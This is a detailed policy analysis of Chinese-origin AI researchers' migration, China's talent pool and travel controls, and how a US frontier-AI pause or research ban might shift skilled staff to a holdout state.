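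The figure also has little to do with China. Stanford HAI took the data from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent in 21 countries, excluding China. The 21 countries' net flows in 2025 add up to almost exactly zero, as they would if Zeki counted only moves among those countries. The losses of India and Canada together are nearly as large as the American gain. If Zeki does count this way, a researcher who moves between Stanford and Tsinghua, in either direction, does not affect the American figure.

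Some of the sudden drop in 2025 may also disappear later, because people are often slow to update their career profiles and Zeki keeps them in their last known country until they do. The delay hides both recent arrivals and recent departures, which pulls the latest net flow towards zero. The AI Index is reasonable evidence that the United States is attracting fewer researchers on balance from countries such as India and Canada, but it isn't enough to tell whether Chinese researchers are going home.

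### Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu

A small number of returnees can still matter a lot, because they tend to go back to run something. Of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed in the United States founded companies there. A researcher with a good job in California has little reason to move to China for the same job, so those who do move have often been offered much more responsibility by a Chinese employer or investor.

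Yang Zhilin is one of the ten. He studied at Tsinghua as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at AI labs at Facebook and Google, and was lead author of several widely cited papers. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), when his doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive replied that he could work from Apple's Beijing office. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023 instead. Investors valued the company at $35 billion in the summer of 2026, and it has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its Kimi K3 model is one of the strongest Chinese rivals to American models.

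More recently, Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, where he was a leading researcher, and made him its chief AI scientist.

Yao came directly from a frontier laboratory, so he would have known which recent approaches had worked there and which had failed. That knowledge could save Tencent months of experiments while it is catching up, but it goes out of date, and one person has only part of the knowledge held across a large laboratory. Yang did his best-known American research before ChatGPT existed. He contributed mostly his own judgement about which research to pursue and his ability to build a team around it. A state advancing alone would need judgement like his more than it would need last year's results from OpenAI.

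Stories like these are poor evidence of how many people are moving, because journalists choose famous people to write about. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers all the sciences, from a Nobel laureate to the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Ten names in half a year are consistent with many returns or hardly any, since the article doesn't count the people who stayed. Journalists also tend to choose people who have succeeded. Few people outside China would know Yang's name if Moonshot had failed, and some of Guo's peers have already given up on their start-ups and joined large companies for steady pay and plenty of compute.

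People who argue the opposite also rely on famous examples. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* uses DeepSeek to argue that talent that never left China is building the country's frontier AI. It overstates the point by describing DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China. Hoover Institution researchers found that some members had studied in the United States.

*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, provides better evidence of a trend. It counts 31 scientists who moved back to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, with more than half of all returnees coming from the United States. The rise is far too steep to be explained by selective reporting. However, the data end in 2022 and cover all fields of science, not just AI. Some of the growth is also to be expected, because the number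 of Chinese scientists going abroad had been rising for decades. Yang and Yao are probably part of a real increase in returns, but the follow-up of 100 researchers suggests that the increase has been slow in elite AI research.

### Visa rules, recruitment and exit bans

American policy mostly discourages people from coming to the United States, while China encourages people abroad to return and this year began making it harder for some of them to leave again.

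| Policy | Likely effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US entry ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers | Fewer people leave China | In force since 2020, with no end date |
| US revocation of some Chinese students' visas | Fewer people leave China, and some return | Began in 2025 |
| US payment of $100,000 for new H-1B visas | American companies hire fewer people from abroad | Due to lapse in September 2026 unless extended |
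| Chinese visa for scientists, and research grants | More foreigners move to China | Available |
| Subsidies from Chinese cities for returning founders | More people return | On offer in November 2026 |
| Chinese exit bans on grounds of technological security | Fewer people leave, but returning is riskier | In force since 15 September 2026 |
| Travel approval for senior Chinese AI staff and some of their families | Fewer people leave, but returning is riskier | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources |

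The 2020 entry ban, which Carnegie links to China's higher retention, is a presidential proclamation aimed at graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military. The Trump administration has since tightened visas for all foreign students and begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with links to their government. These rules mainly affect people at the start of their careers, and students who never get a visa add to the number of researchers who stay in China rather than the number who return.

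The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers with a job offer. A presidential proclamation of September 2025 required employers to pay $100,000 for each new application for someone outside the country. The requirement was to last twelve months unless the president extended it. Immigration officials later explained that the fee did not apply to people already in the United States who were switching from a student visa, which is the usual route for Chinese graduates of American universities. The fee is therefore a bigger obstacle to hiring someone directly from China than to hiring a new graduate in the United States. The most accomplished researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. The student at the University of Texas thought that O-1 holders should be safe, but was not sure what Trump would do next.

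This uncertainty gives Chinese companies a chance to recruit. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, where they looked for Chinese graduates willing to go home. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei that frontier work was now possible in China too. Sheehan agreed that such opportunities had been rare five or ten years earlier. This change probably matters more than any subsidy to researchers who mainly want to work on the best models.

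The subsidies are modest by comparison. Shenzhen gives eligible founders up to one million yuan, or about $150,000, and the Yizhuang district of Beijing offers housing, office space and promises of capital. These sums could help someone start a small software company, but they would not pay for the compute to train a large model. Some researchers return for reasons unrelated to policy. One who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, and said on a podcast that he had gone back for his wife.

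China's newest measures restrict departures. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that officials can now stop people from leaving on suspicion of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. The rules took effect on 15 September (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) and also allow penalties for misconduct abroad (The News International, *China tightens exit restrictions for citizens to safeguard national technology security*, 2026). Japan's Kyodo news agency, cited in RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, described the main targets as executives and engineers at technology companies, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign firms. It was unclear how strictly officials would enforce the rules.

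Since early 2026 the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's sources. In September it began requiring the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies to get permission for even short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Chinese officials had grown more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for $2 billion. They later forced Meta to undo the deal.

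Travel controls keep experienced people in China, but they also make returning a harder decision. A researcher who goes home to lead an AI company may then need permission to leave again, and so may the rest of the family. Bloomberg's reporters thought the controls could push ambitious young researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. If many chose to go, China would keep its current leaders but lose some future ones. The rules are too new for any of the counts to show which effect is larger.

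China's reported travel controls have already complicated a forecast from June 2026. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by an analyst named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described a split in which elite researchers and founders could still cross borders while students and mid-career engineers found it harder. Three months later, China's tightest reported controls applied to founders and executives. Li also worried that tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and rarely write down, stops spreading between countries when people stop moving. That worry has held up better. A Chinese laboratory whose senior staff can't travel keeps their skills but learns less from abroad, which would probably slow it more while it is catching up than once it is ahead.

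## Would a pause itself send researchers to the holdout state?

A pause would probably send some researchers to the holdout state, but too few to enlarge its workforce much. The greater risk is that a few of them would come from the paused laboratories and know how those laboratories built their best models.

Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions now have little professional reason to leave, which helps explain why only about 10% of those there in 2019 had gone home by 2025. The best-equipped laboratories are American, and OpenAI, Google and Meta employ many Chinese researchers, according to KrASIA. Under a pause, an American laboratory might still have several times as many chips as a Chinese one, but its staff could no longer use them to train a stronger model. Researchers who cared mainly about frontier work would have to move to the holdout state or change fields.

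### Reasons to stay

Most researchers also care about pay and family. Frontier companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. A long pause could lower the value of those shares, though a company that kept selling access to its existing models would still have income. Many researchers also have children in school and partners with careers. China's new travel controls make moving there harder to reverse.

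Immigration status could make researchers more or less likely to move to the holdout state. A US citizen or permanent resident who loses a job in a pause can stay in the country, but someone on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave. In a survey cited in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave. If a pause eliminated their jobs, some would have to leave even if they wanted to stay.

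Some researchers would stay because they agreed with the pause. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development if it became necessary, so a signature doesn't prove support for a pause. But someone worried enough to sign seems unlikely to move to another country to keep doing the same work during a pause. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

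The researchers who did move to a holdout would probably be less worried about AI than the colleagues they left behind. The holdout would then gain skilled researchers who were less inclined to argue for caution.

Even during a pause, companies would need people to make models safer, cheaper to run and more useful to customers. Much of that work uses the same skills as frontier research. The amount of it would depend on the rules of the pause, and it would suit some researchers better than others.

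### How many could return

The 2025 NeurIPS data from the Carnegie Endowment give a rough upper bound on how much China could gain from returning researchers. Of the 10,280 researchers traced, 57% are of Chinese origin, and 31% of those, or about 1,820 people, work outside China. About 4,170 researchers of any origin work in China, so if all 1,820 returned, China's pool would grow by about 44%.

Some of the 1,820 researchers live in countries that might not take part in a pause. Chinese-origin researchers seem to make up about 42% of elite researchers in the United States, which would put about 1,480 of the 1,820 there. Many of those work at universities, where a limit on frontier companies would change little. In the follow-up of researchers from the 2019 conference, 41 of the 87 who stayed in the United States worked for American companies. If the same share holds for the 1,480, about 700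 of them work for American companies.

| Who returns | People in the 2025 sample | Growth in China's pool |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese-origin researchers abroad | 1,820 | 44% |
| All those in the United States | 1,480 | 35% |
| All those at American companies | 700 | 17% |
| One in ten of those abroad | 180 | 4% |
| One normal year of returns from the United States | 25 | 0.6% |

If the sample is typical, the whole conference would have the same percentages but about two and a half times as many people, including about 4,500 Chinese-origin elite researchers abroad.

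If one in ten Chinese researchers abroad went home within a year of a pause, they would be returning at about six times the recent rate. That would add only 4% to China's pool of researchers, which more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, the pool grows 4% in about six weeks, and the return of every researcher abroad would equal about 11 months of growth. Part of the past growth came from NeurIPS accepting more papers, so the true periods are somewhat longer.

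The 44% isn't a strict ceiling, because the count misses some people who might move. It leaves out frontier researchers who don't publish, whom a pause would affect most, people who grew up in China but took their first degree elsewhere, and anyone with no connection to China who might go for the work. But for the total to approach 44%, nearly everyone in the count would have to move back to China, including professors whose work the pause had barely changed. A gain of a few percent is much more likely.

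### Why a few people could matter

A few departures could still include a large share of the people who know how to build a frontier model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab in 2025 and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If 15 of those people moved to China, they would increase its elite pool of about 10,400 by less than 0.2%, but they would make up at least a tenth of Luan's group.

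Someone from a frontier laboratory knows what has worked and what has failed, and may also be able to recognise a training run that is going wrong or tell which results from small models tend to disappear in large ones. Employers can protect particular facts with confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that these don't stop general insights and tacit expertise from spreading as people change jobs.

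During a complete pause, a departing researcher's knowledge would stay current much longer than usual, because their former laboratory would no longer be advancing. A researcher who left six months into the pause would still know roughly how to reach the paused frontier, which is what a holdout needs while catching up.

Researchers who move to the holdout state could shorten its catch-up time substantially. A Chinese laboratory that is six months behind and moves at 53% of the leader's old pace would catch up about 11 months after the leader stopped completely. If newcomers could spare the laboratory experiments worth two months of the leader's progress, the gap would shrink to four months and catching up would take about seven and a half. The two months are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much time one former employee would save.

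The first few researchers to arrive would probably matter most, because two people from the same team know many of the same things, and the second saves fewer experiments than the first. A government that prevented nine out of ten departures might therefore prevent much less than nine tenths of the knowledge loss. It would also have to stop theft, because American companies' security is far from able to keep out foreign governments, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. With stolen code and model files, a holdout would need to learn less from new staff, though the files wouldn't supply the judgement of the people who wrote them.

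Once the holdout had caught up, the newcomers might still remember ideas their old employers had planned to try. After trying those, they would contribute mainly their research taste, and its value would depend on the chips available to test their ideas.

### Limits on compute and bans on research

Researchers would usually keep their jobs under a cap on compute but could lose them under a ban on certain kinds of research. The AI Futures Project's proposals, published shortly after the July letter, list human researchers among the things a government could regulate, but none of the four main options limits who may work or where.

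The simplest of the four options is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Companies would still earn money, so they could keep their staff. Researchers could still look for cheaper ways to run existing models, but they couldn't train new ones or run large experiments. If the pause lasted, it would probably push more people to leave than any of the other options, but the AI Futures Project intends it as a stopgap.

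Its second option would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A capability researcher could move to a well-funded safety project at the same company. The third option would let companies use AI systems in their research only if those systems had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Human researchers would keep their jobs and might become more valuable, because their AI assistants would be weaker. Under the fourth option, the government would set a limit on risk, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and companies could continue any work that kept them below the limit.

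The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics. An international body would decide which restricted research to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit.

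Scher and colleagues accept that some experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". They cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for helping these experts. It was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. Scher and colleagues also mention the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as an example of a state paying experts well to work in its interest. A similar scheme for AI looks affordable if only hundreds of researchers are critical, although matching their old pay would be expensive.

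Much of the draft treaty's enforcement would involve researchers. Each country would set penalties for prohibited research, and an international body could monitor where people who had worked on restricted topics were employed. American and Chinese officials could interview them, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which could in principle apply to a researcher who had moved abroad.

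Neither of the draft's two articles on research forbids emigration, but other articles would affect movement indirectly. Member states would offer asylum to people who revealed dangerous AI projects, and to their families, which could draw some researchers out of a holdout. Member states could also use visa bans before taking stronger action against a country that was trying to build superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether employees of a national AI project should have to report their international travel. Reporting would warn a government that someone might be leaving, but it wouldn't stop them.

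Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, so it doesn't fit the case where China is the holdout. If China joined, Chinese-origin researchers who lost their jobs could not go home to continue frontier work. They would have to move to a third country with a much weaker AI industry, where most of them have no family ties. If China stayed out, an American ban on research would be far riskier, because it would put these researchers out of work, and in some cases out of legal residence, while companies in China were hiring.

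The proposals also differ on publication. Scher and colleagues would stop member states from publishing or teaching prohibited research. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from their reserved safety compute, except material such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Chinese laboratories could read what the companies published, so some knowledge would reach them even if no researchers moved. The chance to publish might also persuade some researchers to stay, since frontier companies now keep much of their work secret.

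### Qian Xuesen

The best-known case of a scientist taking critical skills from the United States to China is that of Qian Xuesen, an expert in rocketry and aerodynamics. He left China in 1935 to study in the United States, became a professor at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The FBI questioned him in June 1950 over alleged Communist links, and the government effectively suspended his security clearance and placed him under house arrest in 1951, according to the library exhibition *Early Cold War*. His political views at the time remain unknown.

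In 1955 the United States let Qian go as part of an exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War. UnHerd (2024) quotes Zhou Enlai, China's premier, as saying that getting Qian back "alone made the talks worthwhile". Within a year Qian had helped set up the defence ministry's missile research institute and become its first director. China tested a missile carrying a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

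Qian had been cut off from secret American work for five years when he returned, so his knowledge of it was out of date. He was valuable mainly because he could organise a new field and train people in it. An experienced researcher who moved during an AI pause could help in the same way long after their knowledge of a particular model had stopped being useful.

But Qian had help building the missiles. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers until 1960, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Many other scientists also came back from the United States. In *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (2010), the historian Zuoyue Wang found that of the about 5,000 Chinese students and scientists in the United States after the Communist victory in 1949, hundreds returned and the rest stayed. Other estimates put the returning share above a third. Accounts that give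 Qian all the credit also suit national pride. An essay in Technology's Stories discusses this bias in connection with a permanent exhibition about him in Shanghai.

China was also starting almost from nothing in rocketry, so one experienced leader could make an enormous difference. Even with Qian and Soviet help, 11 years passed between his return and the 1966 test. In AI, China already has strong companies and thousands of elite researchers, so a researcher joining an established laboratory there would add less than Qian did, but could start contributing within months.

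The circumstances of Qian's departure are the closest match to a pause. He went to China after the American government shut him out of his field, while most of his compatriots, whom it treated less harshly, stayed in the United States. A research ban that left foreign staff without work or a secure right to remain would put many more people in a similar position.

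## How concentrated is frontier skill in a few laboratories?

A few hundred people in China can probably lead the training of a frontier model, and roughly two to four thousand more work in the teams around them. Most of the country's elite researchers, about 10,400 by the NeurIPS count, do other kinds of work, so a holdout state would have far fewer people to rely on than that total.

### Who can train a frontier model

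Training a large model takes a long series of expensive decisions, including how big the model will be, what mix of data it learns from and in what order. Post-training follows pretraining, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Engineers also have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and notice early when a run is going wrong.

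Chinese researchers call the sum of these choices a recipe, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 report based on interviews with researchers and recruiters. A paper can describe the recipe that worked, but it usually leaves out the dozens that failed and the signs that they were failing. Few people can learn from mistakes on large models, because one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes over 100 million (about $15 million).

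A recruiter quoted in the report, who goes by York, said about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, drew up a list of core researchers to pursue in 2024, and one of its recruiters said the list had a few hundred names.

Recruiters' figures for China give a rough total close to David Luan's estimate that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining. Another recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that each large company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) a year. A dozen such companies would have 120 to 240 of these people, though recruiters profit from the impression that talent is scarce.

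The teams around these leaders are larger. DeepSeek credited about 150 researchers and engineers on its V3 model in December 2024. If each of the dozen companies has 150 to 300 technical staff working on its models, the total is 1,800 to 3,600. The largest companies may well have more than 300 each.

People with more general AI skills are plentiful. Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) reported that there were more than eleven times as many new AI job postings in September 2025 as a year earlier, yet competition for the jobs had become tougher. A recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that a search on a hiring site turns up thousands of ordinary programmers but fewer than ten people who build large models, and sometimes fewer than five.

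### DeepSeek's authors

Outsiders can study DeepSeek's staff more closely than most laboratories' staff because the company lists its contributors by name. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of researchers' publications, citations and institutions. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

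| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Key team (authors of every paper) | 31 | 31 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of those, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Authors ever at an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, key team | 501 | about 1,200 |

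DeepSeek's key team hardly seems to have changed. Anyone who wrote all seven papers also wrote the first five, so the 31 people in the second round are presumably the same 31 as in the first. DeepSeek credited them on its papers for more than two years while rivals offered its researchers large sums to leave.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce frontier researchers without American help. The 53.5% figure supports this, though it depends on the 85 authors with no known affiliation. If all 85 had worked only in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure. In the first round, the ten authors with profiles but no recorded institution had published very little, which suggests they were mostly young people in their first jobs.

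They also conclude that the United States trains researchers and then loses them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had also gone back, and a longer stay did not make people more likely to remain. But everyone in the study had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, so the sample will contain many people who returned and very few who stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang, who started from researchers in the United States, found that most had stayed.

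The career histories contain errors as well. The 2025 list of American affiliations includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, so OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek staff with other scientists of the same name. Zegart and Johnston also say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied and built his businesses in China. In 2025, half of the 28 key team members with known histories had worked only in China. A year later the number was ten out of 31, and it is unlikely that four of the same people had gone abroad in between. Such errors give foreign careers to people who never left China, so the true share trained entirely there is probably higher than 53.5%.

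The citation figures show that DeepSeek's staff had research experience, though many journalists described them as complete beginners. In 2025 the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median key team member had 501, compared with a median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI's average of 4,403 was much higher than DeepSeek's 1,059 because OpenAI employed a few very famous researchers. The later rise in DeepSeek's median to 681 is weaker evidence of its staff's experience, because each author is credited with all of a paper's citations and DeepSeek's own papers became very popular in 2025. The update also gives the key team's earlier median as roughly 700 instead of 501, so the size of its increase is uncertain.

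Author lists can't show who made the important decisions. About 75% of the 197 people on DeepSeek's V3 paper were researchers or engineers, and most of the others labelled data or worked in business and compliance. On the paper about R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, the company named only 18 of 194 people as core contributors. Those 18 included all four core contributors to an earlier coding model. Some people credited on a paper may also have left the company after helping with an early stage. The lists are consistent with a few dozen people being essential to DeepSeek, but they don't show whether those people could repeat the work elsewhere.

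### The other laboratories

The start-ups that train China's best-known models are small. Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) reported that Moonshot had about 300 employees in April, MiniMax over 400 and Zhipu over 1,000. Zhipu is now called Z.AI, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 981 permanent employees at the end of June, up from 883 a year earlier. The Caixin figures are therefore approximate, and all include salespeople and administrators.

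ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are harder to compare because they don't report the size of their model teams separately from their tens of thousands of other employees. Departures give some idea of how much experience these companies have had. The table combines the staff figures with departures reported by ChinaTechNews, 华尔街见闻 and TMTPOST.

| Laboratory | Known size | Reported departures |
|---|---|---|
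| DeepSeek | 356 authors on papers from 2024 to 2026 | Very few core staff; one recently left to start a company |
| Moonshot | About 300 employees, April 2026 | Few |
| Zhipu | 981 employees, June 2026 | Cheng Ye'an, a main contributor to its GLM-4.5 model, to Moonshot in 2026 |
| ByteDance's Seed team | No separate figure | Nearly 70 technical staff in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | No separate figure | Lin Junyang, technical lead, in March 2026, and Yu Bowen, head of post-training |
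| Tencent's Hunyuan team | No separate figure | Hu Han and Pang Tianyu, two leading multimodal researchers, in 2026; Bo Liefeng, a former department head, is leaving |

Without Seed's headcount, we can't tell how badly the departures hurt it. Seventy people would be 35% of a team of 200 but only 5% of a team of 1,400. The harm also depends on the jobs they held. Feng Jiashi, who led Seed's basic research on vision, now runs a Tencent team working on multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

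A few hundred people at each of a dozen companies is a small workforce for a country of China's size, and it is concentrated in a few cities. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that 93% of the postings with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Frontier jobs in the United States are even more concentrated, with about 85% in San Francisco. Wu and her co-authors suggest that Chinese provinces keep the industry more spread out by subsidising favoured local companies.

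### Poaching and pay

Chinese companies have responded to the shortage mostly by hiring from one another. In *AI人才3次大迁徙*, 徐 (2026) reports a recruiter's account of three waves of poaching, first from Baidu's model team, then from the start-ups and finally from Alibaba. ByteDance made the most generous offers for years, but by 2026 other companies were poaching its staff too.

Companies now recruit from competitors systematically. An employee of one large company told 华尔街见闻 that the company had identified the ten most important people at a competitor and approached each of them. It encouraged those who wouldn't switch jobs to start a company and helped them find investors, since their departure would also weaken the competitor. Companies also learn from people they never hire, because some candidates describe their current team's methods during interviews.

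Top researchers' pay has risen accordingly. According to ChinaTechNews, specialists at Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot with three to five years of experience routinely earn 10 million yuan or more in cash and shares, and recruiters think a senior DeepSeek researcher would no longer consider an offer below 20 million. Ordinary researchers at the large companies earn two to three million. A doctoral intern in a core area can earn 5,000 yuan a day, about half what an intern made in a month two years earlier.

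Zhipu's accounts suggest that very high pay is confined to a small group. The company spent 482 million yuan on pay and share awards in the first half of 2026, or about one million yuan per employee per year. If 20 people earned 10 million yuan a year each, they would take about a fifth of the annual total. If 100 did, nothing would be left for the other 881 employees. The accounts may understate what early employees have gained, because companies record share awards at their value when granted, and Zhipu's shares have since become far more valuable.

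Companies use shares both to attract people and to keep them. In late 2025 ByteDance increased its bonus budget by 35%, spent much more on pay rises and raised the maximum pay for every job grade. It also created "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot, only for staff in its AI businesses. The shares have a set price, ByteDance offers to buy them back, and employees can take more of their pay in this form. Chip companies, whose engineers a holdout would need just as much, have distributed shares more widely. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares to keep their engineers* (Stan, 2026) reports grants to 85% of staff at Cambricon, which designs AI chips, and over 97% at AMEC, which makes equipment for chip factories. One investor told 华尔街见闻 that options can keep an employee whom a competitor wants to hire, but not one determined to start a company.

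Most of this does the Chinese state little harm, because a researcher who moves from ByteDance to Tencent is still working in China. Such moves may even help it. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, and soon made rapid progress in that area, which became the basis of its successful video model, Seedance. The hire spread Alibaba's methods to a second company. Researchers who leave to build applications are a greater loss to frontier work, although the government could easily find them if it badly wanted them back.

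### Merging the teams

A holdout government trying to move quickly might put its best people into one national project. Concentration makes this easier to organise, since the 200 leaders work at about a dozen companies in three cities and recruiters already have lists of their names. China's travel controls would also make it hard for them to avoid the project by leaving the country.

Merging laboratories would avoid duplicated work. Suppose four laboratories each test 100 ideas a month, and 50 of those ideas are common to all four. Together they run 400 tests but try only 250 different ideas. A single project with the same staff and chips could try 400, or 60% more. It could also combine the four laboratories' recipes and pool their chips for larger training runs.

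But the merged project would be worse than the separate laboratories if its output fell by more than 37.5%, from 400 ideas to fewer than 250. A loss that large is possible if important people resign or lose interest, or if thousands of researchers have to wait for a few managers to approve their experiments. Some of the 150 repeated tests are also useful, since a result that four teams find independently is more reliable than one team's result. And the real saving is probably smaller than in the example, because Chinese laboratories already learn much of what the others have tried by poaching staff and reading published papers.

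Tencent's recent history offers evidence for both sides, though it is only one company. Separate departments originally supplied the data, algorithms and compute for its Hunyuan models, and it was hard to say who was responsible when a model turned out badly. TMTPOST argues that this arrangement suits large models poorly because data, training software and reinforcement learning have to be adjusted together. Tencent closed its ten-year-old AI Lab in March 2026 and moved some of its staff to Hunyuan. In July it merged its language and multimodal departments under Yao Shunyu.

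Tencent said in May that its staff and products were using roughly ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the latest Hunyuan model as with the previous one. This suggests that the earlier reorganisation helped, though usage also depends on how hard a company promotes its own model. Hu Han, who led research on multimodal understanding, had decided to leave by the time of the July merger, and Pang Tianyu quit in November after less than nine months at the company. Poaching was constant in this period, so two or three departures don't prove that the merger caused people to leave, and the merged department is too new to judge by its models.

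Even Tencent did not merge everything. Its WeChat messaging service still trains its own model, WeLM, and sends some difficult questions to DeepSeek. WeChat has over a billion users and can't easily charge them for answers, so low cost matters more to it than top performance. A national project would face many more such conflicts, between companies with different owners and products. Alibaba reorganised its AI teams in March, April and June 2026 and, in TMTPOST's view, still hasn't found a structure that suits researchers, cloud salespeople and app developers at once.

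The small laboratories have the most to lose. DeepSeek and Moonshot have produced some of China's strongest models with a few hundred people each, and they have kept their staff better than the large companies have. Young researchers told 华尔街见闻 that they chose start-ups for the chance to work on an important part of a leading model, sometimes turning down higher pay. A ByteDance researcher rejected a competitor's offers because he thought its teams were badly organised. Such researchers might work less well on a project they had not chosen, even if the government could stop them from resigning.

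A ByteDance employee told 华尔街见闻 that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that if a competitor hired one away, the other could take over. A national project that removed all such duplication would normally cost less to run, but a few deaths, defections or resignations could then delay it badly.

Merging laboratories probably helps a holdout more with catching up than with advancing alone past the paused frontier. While catching up, it can put everyone to work on methods that succeeded for the leaders. Past the frontier, a single project under one leader could spend a year on the wrong idea, while several independent laboratories would be more likely to include one trying a better idea. The government could get some of both benefits by making the companies share their recipes and failed experiments but leaving their teams separate. The companies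 would resist giving secrets to competitors, but sharing would disrupt their research much less than a merger.

### How fast new people can learn

Universities can supply many new recruits but not new leaders. Chinese universities have offered undergraduate degrees in AI only since 2019, according to China Daily's *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge*. The first students on a four-year course therefore finished in 2023, and any who went straight on to a five-year doctorate would finish in 2028. Most people in the field studied a related subject such as computer science, so the recent start of AI degrees is a smaller obstacle than these dates suggest. However, 47% of postings for algorithm engineers and model researchers specify at least a master's degree, and an engineer at one leading company said that more than half of his colleagues had doctorates.

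Chinese laboratories are willing to hire people soon after they graduate. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese technical jobs required an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American laboratories. The Chinese average counts campus recruitment as requiring no experience, but among Chinese postings that state a number, the average is still only 3.4 years.

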